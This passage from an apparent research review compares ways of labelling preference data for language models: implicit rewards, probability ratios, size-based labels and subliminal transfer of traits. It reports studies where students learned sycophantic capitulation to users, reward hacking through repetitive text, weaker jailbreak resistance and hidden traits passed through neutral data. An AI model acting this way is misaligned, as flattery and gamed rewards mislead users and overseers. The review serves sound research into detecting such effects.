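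Razin and colleagues conclude that implicit rewards depend more on which tokens an answer contains and less on what it means. The table alone only weakly supports this. Paraphrasing lowered the scores of both kinds of model by 6 to 7 points, while translation lowered the explicit models' scores by 9 to 11 points and the implicit models' by only about 3. The implicit models were already behind on ordinary test answers, which the team explains by arguing that new answers on familiar subjects are a kind of rewording. That is plausible, but a general weakness in the implicit models would produce the same gap.

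Their maths experiment is more convincing. After training on 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, both kinds of model judged 97% of new pairs from that dataset correctly. On RewardBench's maths pairs, which are worded differently, the explicit models scored 98.8% and the implicit ones 51.5%. The implicit models had scored 73.7% on those pairs after training on general chat, so training on maths left them worse at judging maths from another source.

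The most extreme result comes from a small experiment in which models had to prefer agreement with a statement over disagreement. The training answers used four phrases on each side, such as "In my view, the answer is yes" and "My judgement: no", and both kinds of model learned them perfectly. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to 2%, far below chance. But there were only two paraphrases on each side, and both of the agreeing ones began with "My", which had opened only disagreeing answers in training. The implicit models were still relying on surface tokens, but they might have scored higher with other paraphrases.

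### How training on one word lowers another

Training an explicit model on a pair raises its score for a new answer if that answer's internal representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected one's. "Yes" and "certainly" have similar representations, so training that raises the score of one also raises the score of the other.

An implicit model's score consists of token probabilities, and tokens compete for probability. Take a token c in the chosen answer and a token n in some new answer. Training on c changes the log-probability of n in proportion to

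ρ = [n = c] − p(n | context of c) − p(c | context of n) + Σ p(v | context of c) · p(v | context of n).

The bracket is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. A token's context is all the text before it, and the sum runs over every possible token v. The effect also grows with the similarity between the model's representations of the two contexts. The total change is the effects added up over all pairs of tokens, minus the same total for the rejected answer.

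Suppose that in both contexts the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, "certainly" 0.4 and "sure" 0.1. The sum is then 0.42. If the chosen answer contains "yes", ρ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42 for "yes" and 0 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.42 = −0.48 for "certainly". Training therefore raises the probability of "yes" and lowers that of "certainly". It lowers "certainly" more than "sure" because "certainly" was the likelier alternative. In a rejected answer the signs reverse, so lowering the probability of "no" can raise that of "nope". This explains how the ranking of paraphrases can be worse than chance.

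The derivation assumes that only the model's last layer changes. Razin and colleagues trained whole models in their experiments, and the results still went in the predicted direction.

### Scoring answers that a model cannot write

Other researchers had suggested a different reason why implicit rewards are weak. An implicit reward model also generates text, and raising its score for a correct answer means raising its probability of writing that answer. If writing correct answers is harder than checking them, training such a model would seem to be harder than training one only to score answers.

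Razin and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one is hard in general. They trained Pythia-1B, a small open model, on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid and one invalid route. On new networks, the implicit version picked the valid route 99.3% of the time and the explicit version 98.0%. The implicit model produced no valid routes when the team asked it to write one for each network.

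The result shows that a model can score good answers without being able to write them, because a ratio measures relative change. To score correct answers higher by a margin δ, the model needs to raise their probability by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). If δ/β is 2, that factor is 7.4, so a correct answer that started with a probability of one in a billion would still be below one in a hundred million.

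### What carries over to CDR

Razin and colleagues trained their models to score answers, whereas CDR uses models that other developers trained to write them. Competition between tokens should still affect the score from CDR's main pair, because that score is the implicit reward of a DPO model. SFT also raises the probabilities of particular tokens, which suggests that the SFT-over-base score has a similar weakness, though Razin's team didn't study that case.

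The size of the effect is harder to predict. Training on 2,000 pairs for five rounds let the models in the experiment fit over 99% of their training data. A DPO model trained on more varied pairs may rely less on particular words. CDR's labels also cover maths, code and other subjects that may be new to the model, where implicit rewards did comparably or better. Xu and colleagues did not train an explicit reward model on the same data as their DPO model, and they did not test paraphrased answers. A developer could test paraphrases with little effort by rewording a few hundred answers and counting how many labels change.

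Some evidence does come from models trained for writing. In *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used the implicit reward of a Llama 3 8B model, tuned with DPO on English data, to label answers in other languages. With the prompt in English and the answers in Spanish, Russian, German or French, the labels matched GPT-4o's on 61 to 69% of pairs. When the team translated the answers into English before scoring, agreement fell to 46–48%. They blame distortion in the translations. The reward's reliance on surface tokens could also have contributed, since translation replaces all of them.

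In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested whether scores follow a preference stated in the prompt. For example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop. The explicit Tülu 3 8B reward model preferred the matching answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the implicit reward of the Tülu 3 8B DPO model did so in 55.4%. This is a concern for CDR, because customisation only works if the ratio responds to what the prompt asks for. But the prompts in this test had no worked examples or lists of rules, so CDR's longer instructions may have a stronger effect.

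### The length of the answer

Subtracting one model's log-probability from the other's removes much of the effect of length, but the resulting score is still a sum over tokens. If a 20-token answer scores 8 and a 60-token answer scores 12, the longer one becomes the chosen answer, even though it averages 0.20 per token and the shorter one averages 0.40.

Extra length can raise or lower the score, depending on which model's style the answer resembles. In text that the strong model writes, the log-ratio is positive on average because its average is a KL divergence, which can't be negative. Longer answers in that style therefore tend to score higher. In text typical of the weak model, the average is negative, so each additional token tends to lower the score.

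Dividing by length, an obvious correction, can penalise useful content. If the 20-token answer gained a helpful 20-token caveat worth 2 points, its total would rise from 8 to 10, but its average would fall from 0.40 to 0.25. Dividing by length also departs from DPO's derivation, which gives the sum.

Averaging log-probability over tokens does not guarantee short answers either. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a student model trained with a bonus for high average log-probability under a single model. The student learned to write repetitive text, which is easy to predict. Its answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and their quality rating fell by half. A probability ratio may be less vulnerable, because a weak model also assigns high probability to repetitive text.

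Yang and colleagues subtracted a length penalty instead:

score = β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) − α|y|.

They set α to make the chosen and rejected answers as similar in length as possible, then trained the model on its own labels in two rounds. The win rates below are against GPT-4 Turbo, averaged over five languages.

| Labels | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Answer length compared with the start |
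|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 12.3% | 13.7% | – |
| Round 1, no penalty | 14.3% | 23.1% | +46% |
| Round 1, with penalty | 16.5% | 21.9% | +19% |
| Round 2, previous model as reference | 16.7% | 26.6% | +40% |
| Round 2, original SFT model as reference | 18.2% | 26.4% | +33% |

The penalty cut the growth in length by more than half and improved the length-controlled result, but it slightly reduced raw wins. Length still grew, even though the training pairs were roughly balanced.

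Keeping the original SFT model as the reference in the second round made answers slightly shorter and raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.5 points. Yang and colleagues think that if the reference changes every round, the score can drift with the model and pick up any growing preference for length. The result fits Xu and colleagues' finding that a checkpoint's immediate predecessor is often a poor choice of weak model, but 1.5 points is a small difference given that each version appears to have been run only once.

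### Access, tokenizers and cost

The method needs the log-probability of each answer under both models, even when neither model wrote it. A service that reports probabilities only for text its model generates can't provide this. In practice, this limits the method to open models and those a company runs itself, so developers usually can't use the strongest closed models.

Probability-ratio scores also require the weaker checkpoint, which the original developer may not have released. For DPO models, *Reward Auditor* (2025) describes a fallback that treats the missing model's probability as 1 for every answer. The score is then just the strong model's log-probability, so it loses the advantages of subtracting the weaker model's.

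The two models should share a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise their log-probabilities can't be subtracted token by token, and their per-token averages aren't comparable. Fein and colleagues avoided this problem in their comparison of models by dividing log-probabilities by the number of bytes in the text, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer. This puts the numbers on a common scale but doesn't correct for other differences between model families.

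Each answer takes two scoring passes, one per model, while an explicit reward model needs only one, and the customised prompt makes each pass longer. The passes still use much less compute than a judge that writes out its reasoning, and their number grows only linearly with the number of answers.

### Every difference between the two models

Even with a good pair of models and a correction for length, the ratio reflects all the differences between the two models, not only differences in quality. Suppose tuning made the strong model more accurate and also more likely to use bullet points, so that correctness adds 2 points to an answer's score and bullet points add 3. A wrong answer in bullet points then scores higher than a correct one in plain prose. Xu and colleagues ask for a strong model that is better in every respect, but few real pairs will meet that condition, and a preference for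 bullet points isn't clearly better or worse.

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, show how arbitrary these differences can be across model families. They asked Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B for a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and compared the probabilities the models gave to every token they share. The raw log-ratio was unusable because it gave extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would write. For example, a token with probabilities of one in a billion and one in 100 trillion under the two models has a log-ratio of 11.5, while a token with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 has a log-ratio of only 1.1.

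The team therefore multiplied each log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With Llama as the strong model, "Freedom" then ranked first out of more than 85,000 tokens and "Love" ranked second to last, just above a marker for bold type. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 chat models the team tried. A developer who labelled data with the Llama-to-Gemma ratio would teach the student model these preferences, along with Llama's formatting habits, whether or not they make answers better.

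Explicit reward models have this problem too. Christian and colleagues found the same contrast between Llama and Gemma in ten leading reward models, even when the preference data and training were identical. A probability ratio between two models from the same family might be less affected, since it should cancel the biases they share, but Christian and colleagues didn't test this.

Within a model family, a developer can look for unwanted differences by editing one feature of an answer at a time, such as its formatting or politeness, and measuring how much the score changes. This test covers only the features the developer thinks to edit. Experiments with hidden traits suggest that text can also contain differences that readers would not notice.

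## Using the size of the answering model as the label

A difference in size between two models can also produce preference labels, without a judge scoring the answers or a person reading them. The larger and the smaller model each answer the same prompt, and the larger model's answer is labelled chosen and the smaller model's rejected.

The log-ratio score uses two models to score answers that any model may have written. This method instead has a larger and a smaller model write the answers, and always labels the larger model's answer as better. It therefore needs no token probabilities or shared tokenizer. But because it ignores the answers' content, the label is wrong whenever the smaller model writes the better answer.

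### Matching the Tülu 3 recipe

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* makes the main case for the method. It proposes that the difference in quality between two answers (the delta) can improve a student model even if neither answer is better than what the student already writes.

The team tested this on the recipe for Tülu 3. The original developers had strong models such as Llama 3.1 70B answer about 271,000 prompts and had GPT-4o score the answers, which cost about $10,000. The team kept the prompts and the student, an 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but took the chosen answers from Qwen2.5 3B and the rejected ones from Qwen2.5 1.5B. Generating these answers took about 6% of the original computation. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction-following.

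| Training pairs | Chosen model's own score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The 0.4-point lead over the original pairs is too small to mean much, but matching them is impressive. When GPT-4o relabelled the best set of pairs, it agreed with the size labels on 80.5% of them. The student trained on GPT-4o's labels scored 62.9, so using a judge would not have helped here.

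The averages understate how well the chosen models do on some tasks. Qwen2.5 3B scores 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's starting score of 31.2, so the student may have risen to 42.6 simply by learning from a better model. The weakest pair gives clearer evidence that a student can learn from models weaker than itself. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the student started at 76.0, above both Qwen2.5 1.5B (66.2) and Qwen2.5 0.5B (39.2), and training on their answers raised its score to 79.8.

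A pilot experiment used only UltraFeedback pairs whose answers came from models weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the chosen answers lowered Llama 3.1 8B's average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

The team proves that this is possible in a much simpler setting, logistic regression, where models sort random points into two classes separated by a plane through the origin. Each model is a direction θ in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between θ and the true direction θ*. A model at 0° is always right, one at 36° is right 80% of the time, and one at 90° does no better than chance.

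The student learns to prefer the labels of a better teacher, θ_c, over those of a worse one, θ_r. Points on which the teachers agree have no effect, because the two terms in the loss cancel. Averaged over all points, each update moves the student in the direction

θ_c / |θ_c| − θ_r / |θ_r|.

Let α_c and α_r be the cosines of the angles that the first and second teachers make with θ*. The part of the update along θ* is proportional to α_c − α_r, which is positive whenever the first teacher is better than the second, even if both are poor. The rest of the update consists of the teachers' errors. At first these do little harm unless they point the same way as the student's own errors. That is unlikely if the errors are unrelated, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular.

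For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the team calculates that 2,000 dimensions are enough for at least 90% of such teacher pairs to help. The teachers' cosines are 0.59 and 0.31, so the useful part of the update is the difference, 0.28. This gives only a small gain. If all the errors are perpendicular, stopping at the best moment raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%. Training indefinitely would lower it to 57%, below both teachers, because the teachers' errors keep accumulating.

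The proof therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its size. It also suggests that developers should stop early, which fits the later finding in *Olmo 3* that scores on AlpacaEval and a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs.

One weakness is the assumption that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Two language models can differ in simple, consistent ways, such as how often they use headings, and a student can easily learn these differences.

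### Three bold sections over two

One experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* shows how far a student model can extrapolate a simple difference. The researchers counted the bold section headings in answers from Llama 3.2 3B, then trained the model on answers with a fixed number of headings.

| Training | Bold sections per answer |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with three | 4.4 |
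| DPO, three preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two preferred to three | 1.1 |
| DPO, three preferred to three | 6.1 |

SFT moved the model towards the three sections in its examples. DPO pushed it far past three, until it made nearly every word a heading. The pairs only indicate that more sections are better, not how many are enough, and DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between the implicit rewards grows.

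The team defined more sections as better for this experiment, so the training was very successful by that measure, even though a reader would find the answers useless. Training extrapolates whatever difference the pairs contain, whether it is a harmless habit, a useful skill or a fault. If the larger model flatters users slightly more than the smaller one, the student may learn to flatter them a lot.

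Something like this may have happened with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Qwen2.5 3B scores 57.6 for resisting them, lower than the 1.5B model's 71.1. Training on pairs from these two models lowered the student's score from 90.1 to 74.7, and the team suspects that the student learned the difference between them. This can't be the full explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B resists jailbreaks better than the 1B model, yet training on the Llama pairs also lowered the student's score, to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 pairs lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts that all these datasets share may be part of the cause.

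### How large the gap should be

The team also made 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The student's score rose as the gap between the paired models' ratings grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off.

Training on two of the datasets made the student worse. In these datasets, the chosen answers came from the 72B model and the rejected answers from the 32B or 14B model. As training went on, the student gave lower probability to both the chosen and the rejected answers. The team guesses that DPO teaches the student to avoid good answers when both answers are much better than its own.

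Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, examined how the chosen and rejected answers need to differ in mathematical reasoning. The student was Nvidia's Nemotron 8B. Pairs labelled by size, with s1-7B's answer chosen over s1-3B's, worked about as well as pairs of DeepSeek-R1 answers in which a checker had confirmed that the chosen answer was right and the rejected one wrong. Replacing s1-7B with stronger models hardly improved the student's maths but did improve its science and coding.

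Lee and colleagues then took both answers from one model and tried all four combinations of right and wrong. Every combination raised the student's maths score, from 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one right. They conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than the final answer. Some of the gain might also come from DPO with almost any labels, in which case less of it is due to the size labels.

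In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, however, reversing the labels did lower performance. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.9 before training, 64.3 after learning to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B Llama model, and 63.2 after training with the labels reversed. These differences are small, but they are in the expected directions.

### Olmo 3 and judged pairs

The Allen Institute for AI used the method on a larger scale for Olmo 3, released in late 2025, with a much wider gap in model size. Answers from Qwen3 32B were labelled as preferred over those from Qwen3 0.6B. In the developers' tests on the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, SFT on the 32B model's answers lowered a 7-billion-parameter student's average score from 70.3 to 64.5. DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9, although instruction-following got worse.

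The harm from imitation is surprising because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 on these benchmarks. The developers think its answers were still weaker than the data the student had already been trained on.

For the version that answers directly, they also tried to modernise their older method, in which a judge rates answers from a pool of models. They replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and updated the pool. The table gives averages over nine benchmarks.

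| Source of the pairs | Student's score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 |
| Older judged pairs, from Olmo 2 | 55.5 |
| Newer judge and answer pool | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst answer as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Size labels only | 57.6 |
| Size labels and judged pairs together | 60.4 |

The better judge and better answers brought no gain. The developers say this was because nearly every model in the new pool was good, so the chosen and rejected answers hardly differed. They fixed this by adding answers from weak models for each prompt and using the lowest-rated answer as the rejected one.

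Combining the two kinds of pairs gave the best result, but most of the additional gain came from one benchmark. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, the score rose from 49.5 with size labels alone to 66.9 with both. The average gain over the other eight benchmarks was 1.0 point. Combining the pairs still makes sense because they have different strengths. Size labels alone gave a better score on MATH (79.1, against 72.6 for the improved judged pairs), while the judged pairs gave better instruction-following (82.3 against 78.6). The chat data also had the length cap described earlier.

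### The limits of a single pair of models

The strongest evidence against relying on size labels alone comes from *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (October 2026). The team took a preference dataset made for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models. They kept the prompts, replaced the answers with those of a single pair of models, and labelled them by model size. They did this with five pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families.

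The students were six chat models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, plus the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B. Four of the chat models trained on all five versions of the data. The table shows how many points they gained on average over seven benchmarks. The last column is from a later experiment with answers from nine models.

| Student | Judged data | One pair, size labels (average of five) | Nine models, no judge |
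|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

Single pairs produce almost no gain. Preferring Qwen3 4B's answers over Qwen3 0.6B's made three of the six chat models worse, one by 3 points, while the judged data improved all six. The mismatch between the prompts and the students doesn't explain this, because OLMo 2 1B, for which the dataset was designed, gained 4.80 points from the judged data but lost 0.14 on average from the single pairs.

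The team's explanation starts from features that have nothing to do with quality, such as bullet points. Suppose the larger model uses a feature in a share p_c of its answers and the smaller one in a share p_r. Someone who sees only that feature can then guess the label with accuracy

½ + ½ · |p_c − p_r|.

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, then choosing the answer with bullet points, and guessing when both or neither have them, matches the label 75% of the time. Collecting more prompts doesn't help, because the same two models write every pair. With a more varied pool of models, a model that often uses bullet points sometimes writes the rejected answer, so bullet points predict the label less reliably.

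The data did contain such shortcuts. Qwen3 4B wrote the longer answer in 82% of its pairs, whereas the chosen answer was longer in 55% of the judged pairs. The OLMo 2 pairs had no such length gap, but formatting often revealed the label in maths. During training, students also ranked the single-pair data correctly about 27 percentage points more often than the judged data, without a matching improvement on the benchmarks.

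This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it. The team did not remove the formatting differences and retrain, which they consider impractical for such a varied dataset. A large gap in quality, like the one between Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, would also make pairs easy to rank. Training every run on about 128,000 pairs may also have hurt results, since the Olmo 3 developers had found that the best amount varies by task. The team did try lower learning rates for the single pairs, after seeing that higher ones often did serious damage.

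The nine-model experiment tests the explanation more directly. The team sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score, because size is a poor guide to quality across families. For each prompt, the chosen answer came from a higher tier than the rejected one, so middle-tier models supplied both chosen and rejected answers. Three of the four students gained more than with a single pair, as predicted, but all four gained less than with the judge.

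Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, had better results with size labels. They trained Qwen3 8B separately on data from each of several model pairs, stored what it learned from each pair in a small set of additional weights, and then merged these sets. Merging three pairs raised its average on reasoning benchmarks by 6.8 points, compared with 4.7 for the best single pair. On tasks that involve searching for information, merging four pairs raised its average by 7.3 points, compared with 3.0 for the best single pair. Training on all the pairs mixed together did worse than training on the best single pair, so adding more models doesn't always help. In that mixture, the larger model of each family still wrote every chosen answer, which may be why the variety didn't help.

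## Unwanted traits passed on through labels on neutral text

A student can learn formatting habits or flattery because the answers in its training pairs contain them. It can also pick up a trait that nothing in its training data mentions, which is called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the standard example, in which a teacher model told to love cats writes sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal. Researchers first showed the effect in 2025 with text that the teacher had written. More recent experiments test whether labels and scores, which carry much less information, can have the same effect.

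### A favourite animal in ranked numbers

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), Qwen2.5 7B served as both student and judge. The student had no special instructions and wrote five continuations of each number sequence. The judge computed each continuation's log-probability twice, once with a prompt about loving a particular animal and once with a neutral prompt. The continuation whose log-probability gained most from the animal prompt, relative to the neutral one, became the chosen answer, and the one that gained least became the rejected answer.

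The team trained the student with DPO on up to 30,000 pairs, then asked it to pick its favourite from five animals. The table shows the change in the probability that the student picked the judge's animal, apparently in percentage points, compared with a control student whose labels came from the neutral prompt alone.

| Judge's animal | Normal labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.5 | −7.9 |
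| Lion | +9.5 | −3.7 |
| Panda | +0.3 | −1.1 |

For cats and lions, swapping the labels reversed the effect, which is good evidence that the labels caused it. Results for pandas hardly changed. With DPO, a second round of training shrank the gap between normal and swapped labels for all three animals. The effect grew over repeated rounds, as the abstract claims, only with SFT on the chosen continuations, where the effects were small.

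The design makes transfer unusually easy. The judge's score is the log-ratio of the probabilities that one model assigns to a continuation under two prompts, which isolates the effect of the animal prompt. Xu and colleagues tried a similar single-model variant with safety instructions. Picking the best and worst of five continuations conveys up to 4.3 bits, rather than the single bit per label that Magistrali and colleagues describe.

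The study also tested a more ordinary judge, which compared two continuations and picked one. When this judge was only prompted to have a favourite animal, students trained on its labels liked the animal less than students trained on the swapped labels did. A judge fine-tuned to like the animal had the intended effect for lions and pandas but not for cats. The study reports no repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

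### Reinforcement learning from a judge's scores

*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) tested a judge's full score, without subtracting a neutral one. The students, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B, wrote lists of numbers or invented words. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to prefer one animal. It scored each list by its log-probability, and training reinforced the lists that scored higher than others written for the same prompt. Each run was paired with another that had the same starting point but a judge that preferred a different animal, so that changes common to both would cancel out.

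Kim and Choi tested 48 settings, combining two students, two kinds of text, two ways of giving the judge its preference and six pairs of animals. They excluded two settings because the students wrote too few valid lists. Holding the expected share of false positives to 5%, they found transfer in 17 of the remaining 46. They didn't detect it in the other 29, though it may have occurred there.

The effects were small. In a typical setting where transfer occurred, the ratio of the two animals' probabilities differed between the twin students by a factor of about 1.07. If one student gave both names equal probability, the other would split them about 52 to 48. Kim and Choi also sampled answers in twelve settings. The choice of animal shifted in two of them, but neither shift was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

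But the evidence that the scores caused the transfer is strong. In two settings, Kim and Choi removed only the part of the reward on which the twin judges differed. The students still changed as much overall, but the transfer disappeared.

The hidden signal consisted of fairly mundane preferences. Judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, and each animal prompt made them slightly prefer either larger or smaller numbers. Changing "love" to "hate" in the prompt left most of the number preferences in place, so much of the effect came from simply naming the animal in the prompt.

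Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, each of which can fail:

1. Emission: the trait affects the judge's scores.
2. Absorption: the higher-scoring texts are ones that also push the student towards the trait when training reinforces them.
3. Transfer: these pushes add up over training instead of cancelling out.
4. Behaviour: the change reaches the words the student would actually use in an answer. A higher probability for "sloth" inside a sentence need not raise "Sloth" as the first word of a reply.

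A developer can measure emission and absorption before training, using a sample of texts from the untrained student. Emission was present in 45 of the 46 settings, so it isn't a very useful warning sign. Absorption is more informative, and its correlation with transfer was 0.49 across 35 settings, but it is a poor yes-or-no test. A classifier based on absorption was right in about 57% of settings, while always predicting "no established transfer" would have been right in about 61%.

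With judges from the other model family, Kim and Choi did not establish transfer in any of the 46 settings. The average effect was 0.002 on their scale, compared with 0.016 for judges built from the student's own model. The trait still affected these judges' scores, but they favoured different texts, which didn't push the student in a consistent direction. Kim and Choi also found no transfer in 16 tests with 8-billion-parameter judges. Half of those judges came from the student's own family, so sharing a family with the student is apparently not enough for transfer.

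The same method gave mixed results for judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers. The student had shifted by the end of training in six of twelve settings, but in two of those it moved away from the judge's preference. Such transfer is a safety concern in principle, but the effect was very small. Where the student's implied choices followed the judge, they shifted by at most one percentage point.

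### Sycophancy from ordinary answers

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect in a dataset used to train a released model, Olmo 3 7B. The paper studies sycophantic agreement, in which a model abandons a correct answer because the user objects. The test used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly. After each correct answer, the user objected in one of 11 ways, such as asking "Are you sure?" or claiming that an expert disagreed. The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time, and the DPO model did so 31.6% of the time.

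Nearly half the DPO pairs were size-labelled pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B. Training on these alone gave a rate of 38.1%, compared with 21.1% for training on the similar number of pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

The pairs don't visibly teach sycophancy. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of them, and none of the chosen answers wrongly gave in. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, found that about 6% of chosen answers and 6% of rejected ones agreed with the user's view. When exactly one answer endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the visible content should, if anything, have made the student less sycophantic.

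As a control, the team swapped the labels, making the small model's answers the chosen ones. The student's rate fell to 0.6%. Swapping also lowered the student's accuracy on the full question set from 56% to 39%, partly because the student often gave no usable answer. The team then repeated the experiment with other pairs of models on the same prompts.

| Chosen over rejected | Their own sycophancy rates | Student's rate (12.5% before training) |
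|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 13.6%, 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | 5.3%, 0.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B over 4B | 13.6%, 6.7% | 29.8% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 6.7%, 0.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen3 14B over 4B | 5.3%, 6.7% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B over 3.2 1B | 44.9%, 24.2% | 22.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 26.3%, 24.2% | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | 46.4%, 27.1% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 32B over 14B | 13.6%, 5.3% | 15.8% |
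| Llama 3.1 8B over 3.2 3B | 44.9%, 26.3% | 13.8% |
| OLMo 2 32B over 7B | 27.1%, 46.4% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | 6.7%, 5.3% | 6.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B over 3.1 8B | 24.2%, 44.9% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 32B | 0.6%, 13.6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 4B | 0.6%, 6.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 0.6B over 14B | 0.6%, 5.3% | 0.2% |

Blank and colleagues conclude that the student learns the difference in sycophancy between the two models. The log ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explains 76% of the variation in the student's rate. This falls to about 18% without the six pairings that include Qwen3 0.6B, which is almost never sycophantic.

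Model size predicts the results about as well as sycophancy does. In 14 of the 16 pairings, the student's rate rose when the larger model's answers were chosen and fell when the smaller model's were. Which model was more sycophantic also predicts the right direction in 14. The two OLMo 2 pairings support the sycophancy explanation, and the two between Qwen3 14B and 4B support size. The choice of models clearly changed the student's behaviour, but it isn't settled which difference between them was responsible.

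The increase also depends on how the user objects. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed that rate.

The pattern did hold for a second student, Tülu 3 8B. Training on its original preference pairs, which GPT-4o had judged, lowered the rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Training on new answers to the same prompts, with Qwen3 32B's answer chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's, raised it to 27.0%.

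### Choosing and checking an annotator

None of these students had more than 8 billion parameters, and the animal preferences and the liking for rudeness were artificial. The two studies of artificial traits also found their clearest effects with scores based on log-probabilities. For a developer who asks an unrelated judge for written verdicts, length bias and self-preference are better documented than this kind of transfer. Sycophancy from size labels deserves more attention because the effect was large and nobody had planted the trait.

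Kim and Choi's results are another reason to choose an annotator from a different family, but using a different family doesn't guarantee protection. Qwen3's answers changed students built on OLMo and Llama. Hu and colleagues selected pairs from a real dataset with the help of a small OLMo model, and those pairs made students from other families more sycophantic or more hostile. Because the pairs were selected deliberately, the result doesn't show that a typical preference dataset would have the same effect.

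Blank and colleagues recommend pairing models with similar sycophancy rates, which in practice could mean having a judge choose from a large pool. The judged pool is better supported by evidence. Matching rates may not be enough, since pairs from Llama 3.2 3B and 1B, which have nearly the same rate, still raised the student's sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 21.9%. Testing the student itself for sycophancy before and after training is safer.

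The team filtered out up to 60,000 suspicious pairs with a method that had reduced another unwanted behaviour, but sycophancy stayed the same. A random 10,000 of the size-labelled pairs raised the student's rate only to 14.3%, while 75,000 raised it to 31.1%. The signal seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so inspecting individual pairs is unlikely to find it.

Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, examines a dataset as a whole by searching for a written instruction that would make a model's preferences fit the labels. On pairs selected to carry sycophancy or malice, at least one of three searches usually produced text from which another model could identify the trait. Random pairs from the same dataset almost always gave generic instructions. The recovered text can include invented material, and one instruction about sycophancy also mentioned carbohydrates. The team tested SALVE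 only on datasets built to carry a trait. SALVE also found traits in number sequences that had not changed the student, so a positive result justifies testing the student but doesn't prove harm.

A test for one named trait can miss changes in related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 traits each for cities, animals and colours, and found that a trait similar to the teacher's often increased more in the student than the teacher's own trait did. The students trained on text from the teacher, so it is unclear whether training on labels would have the same effect.

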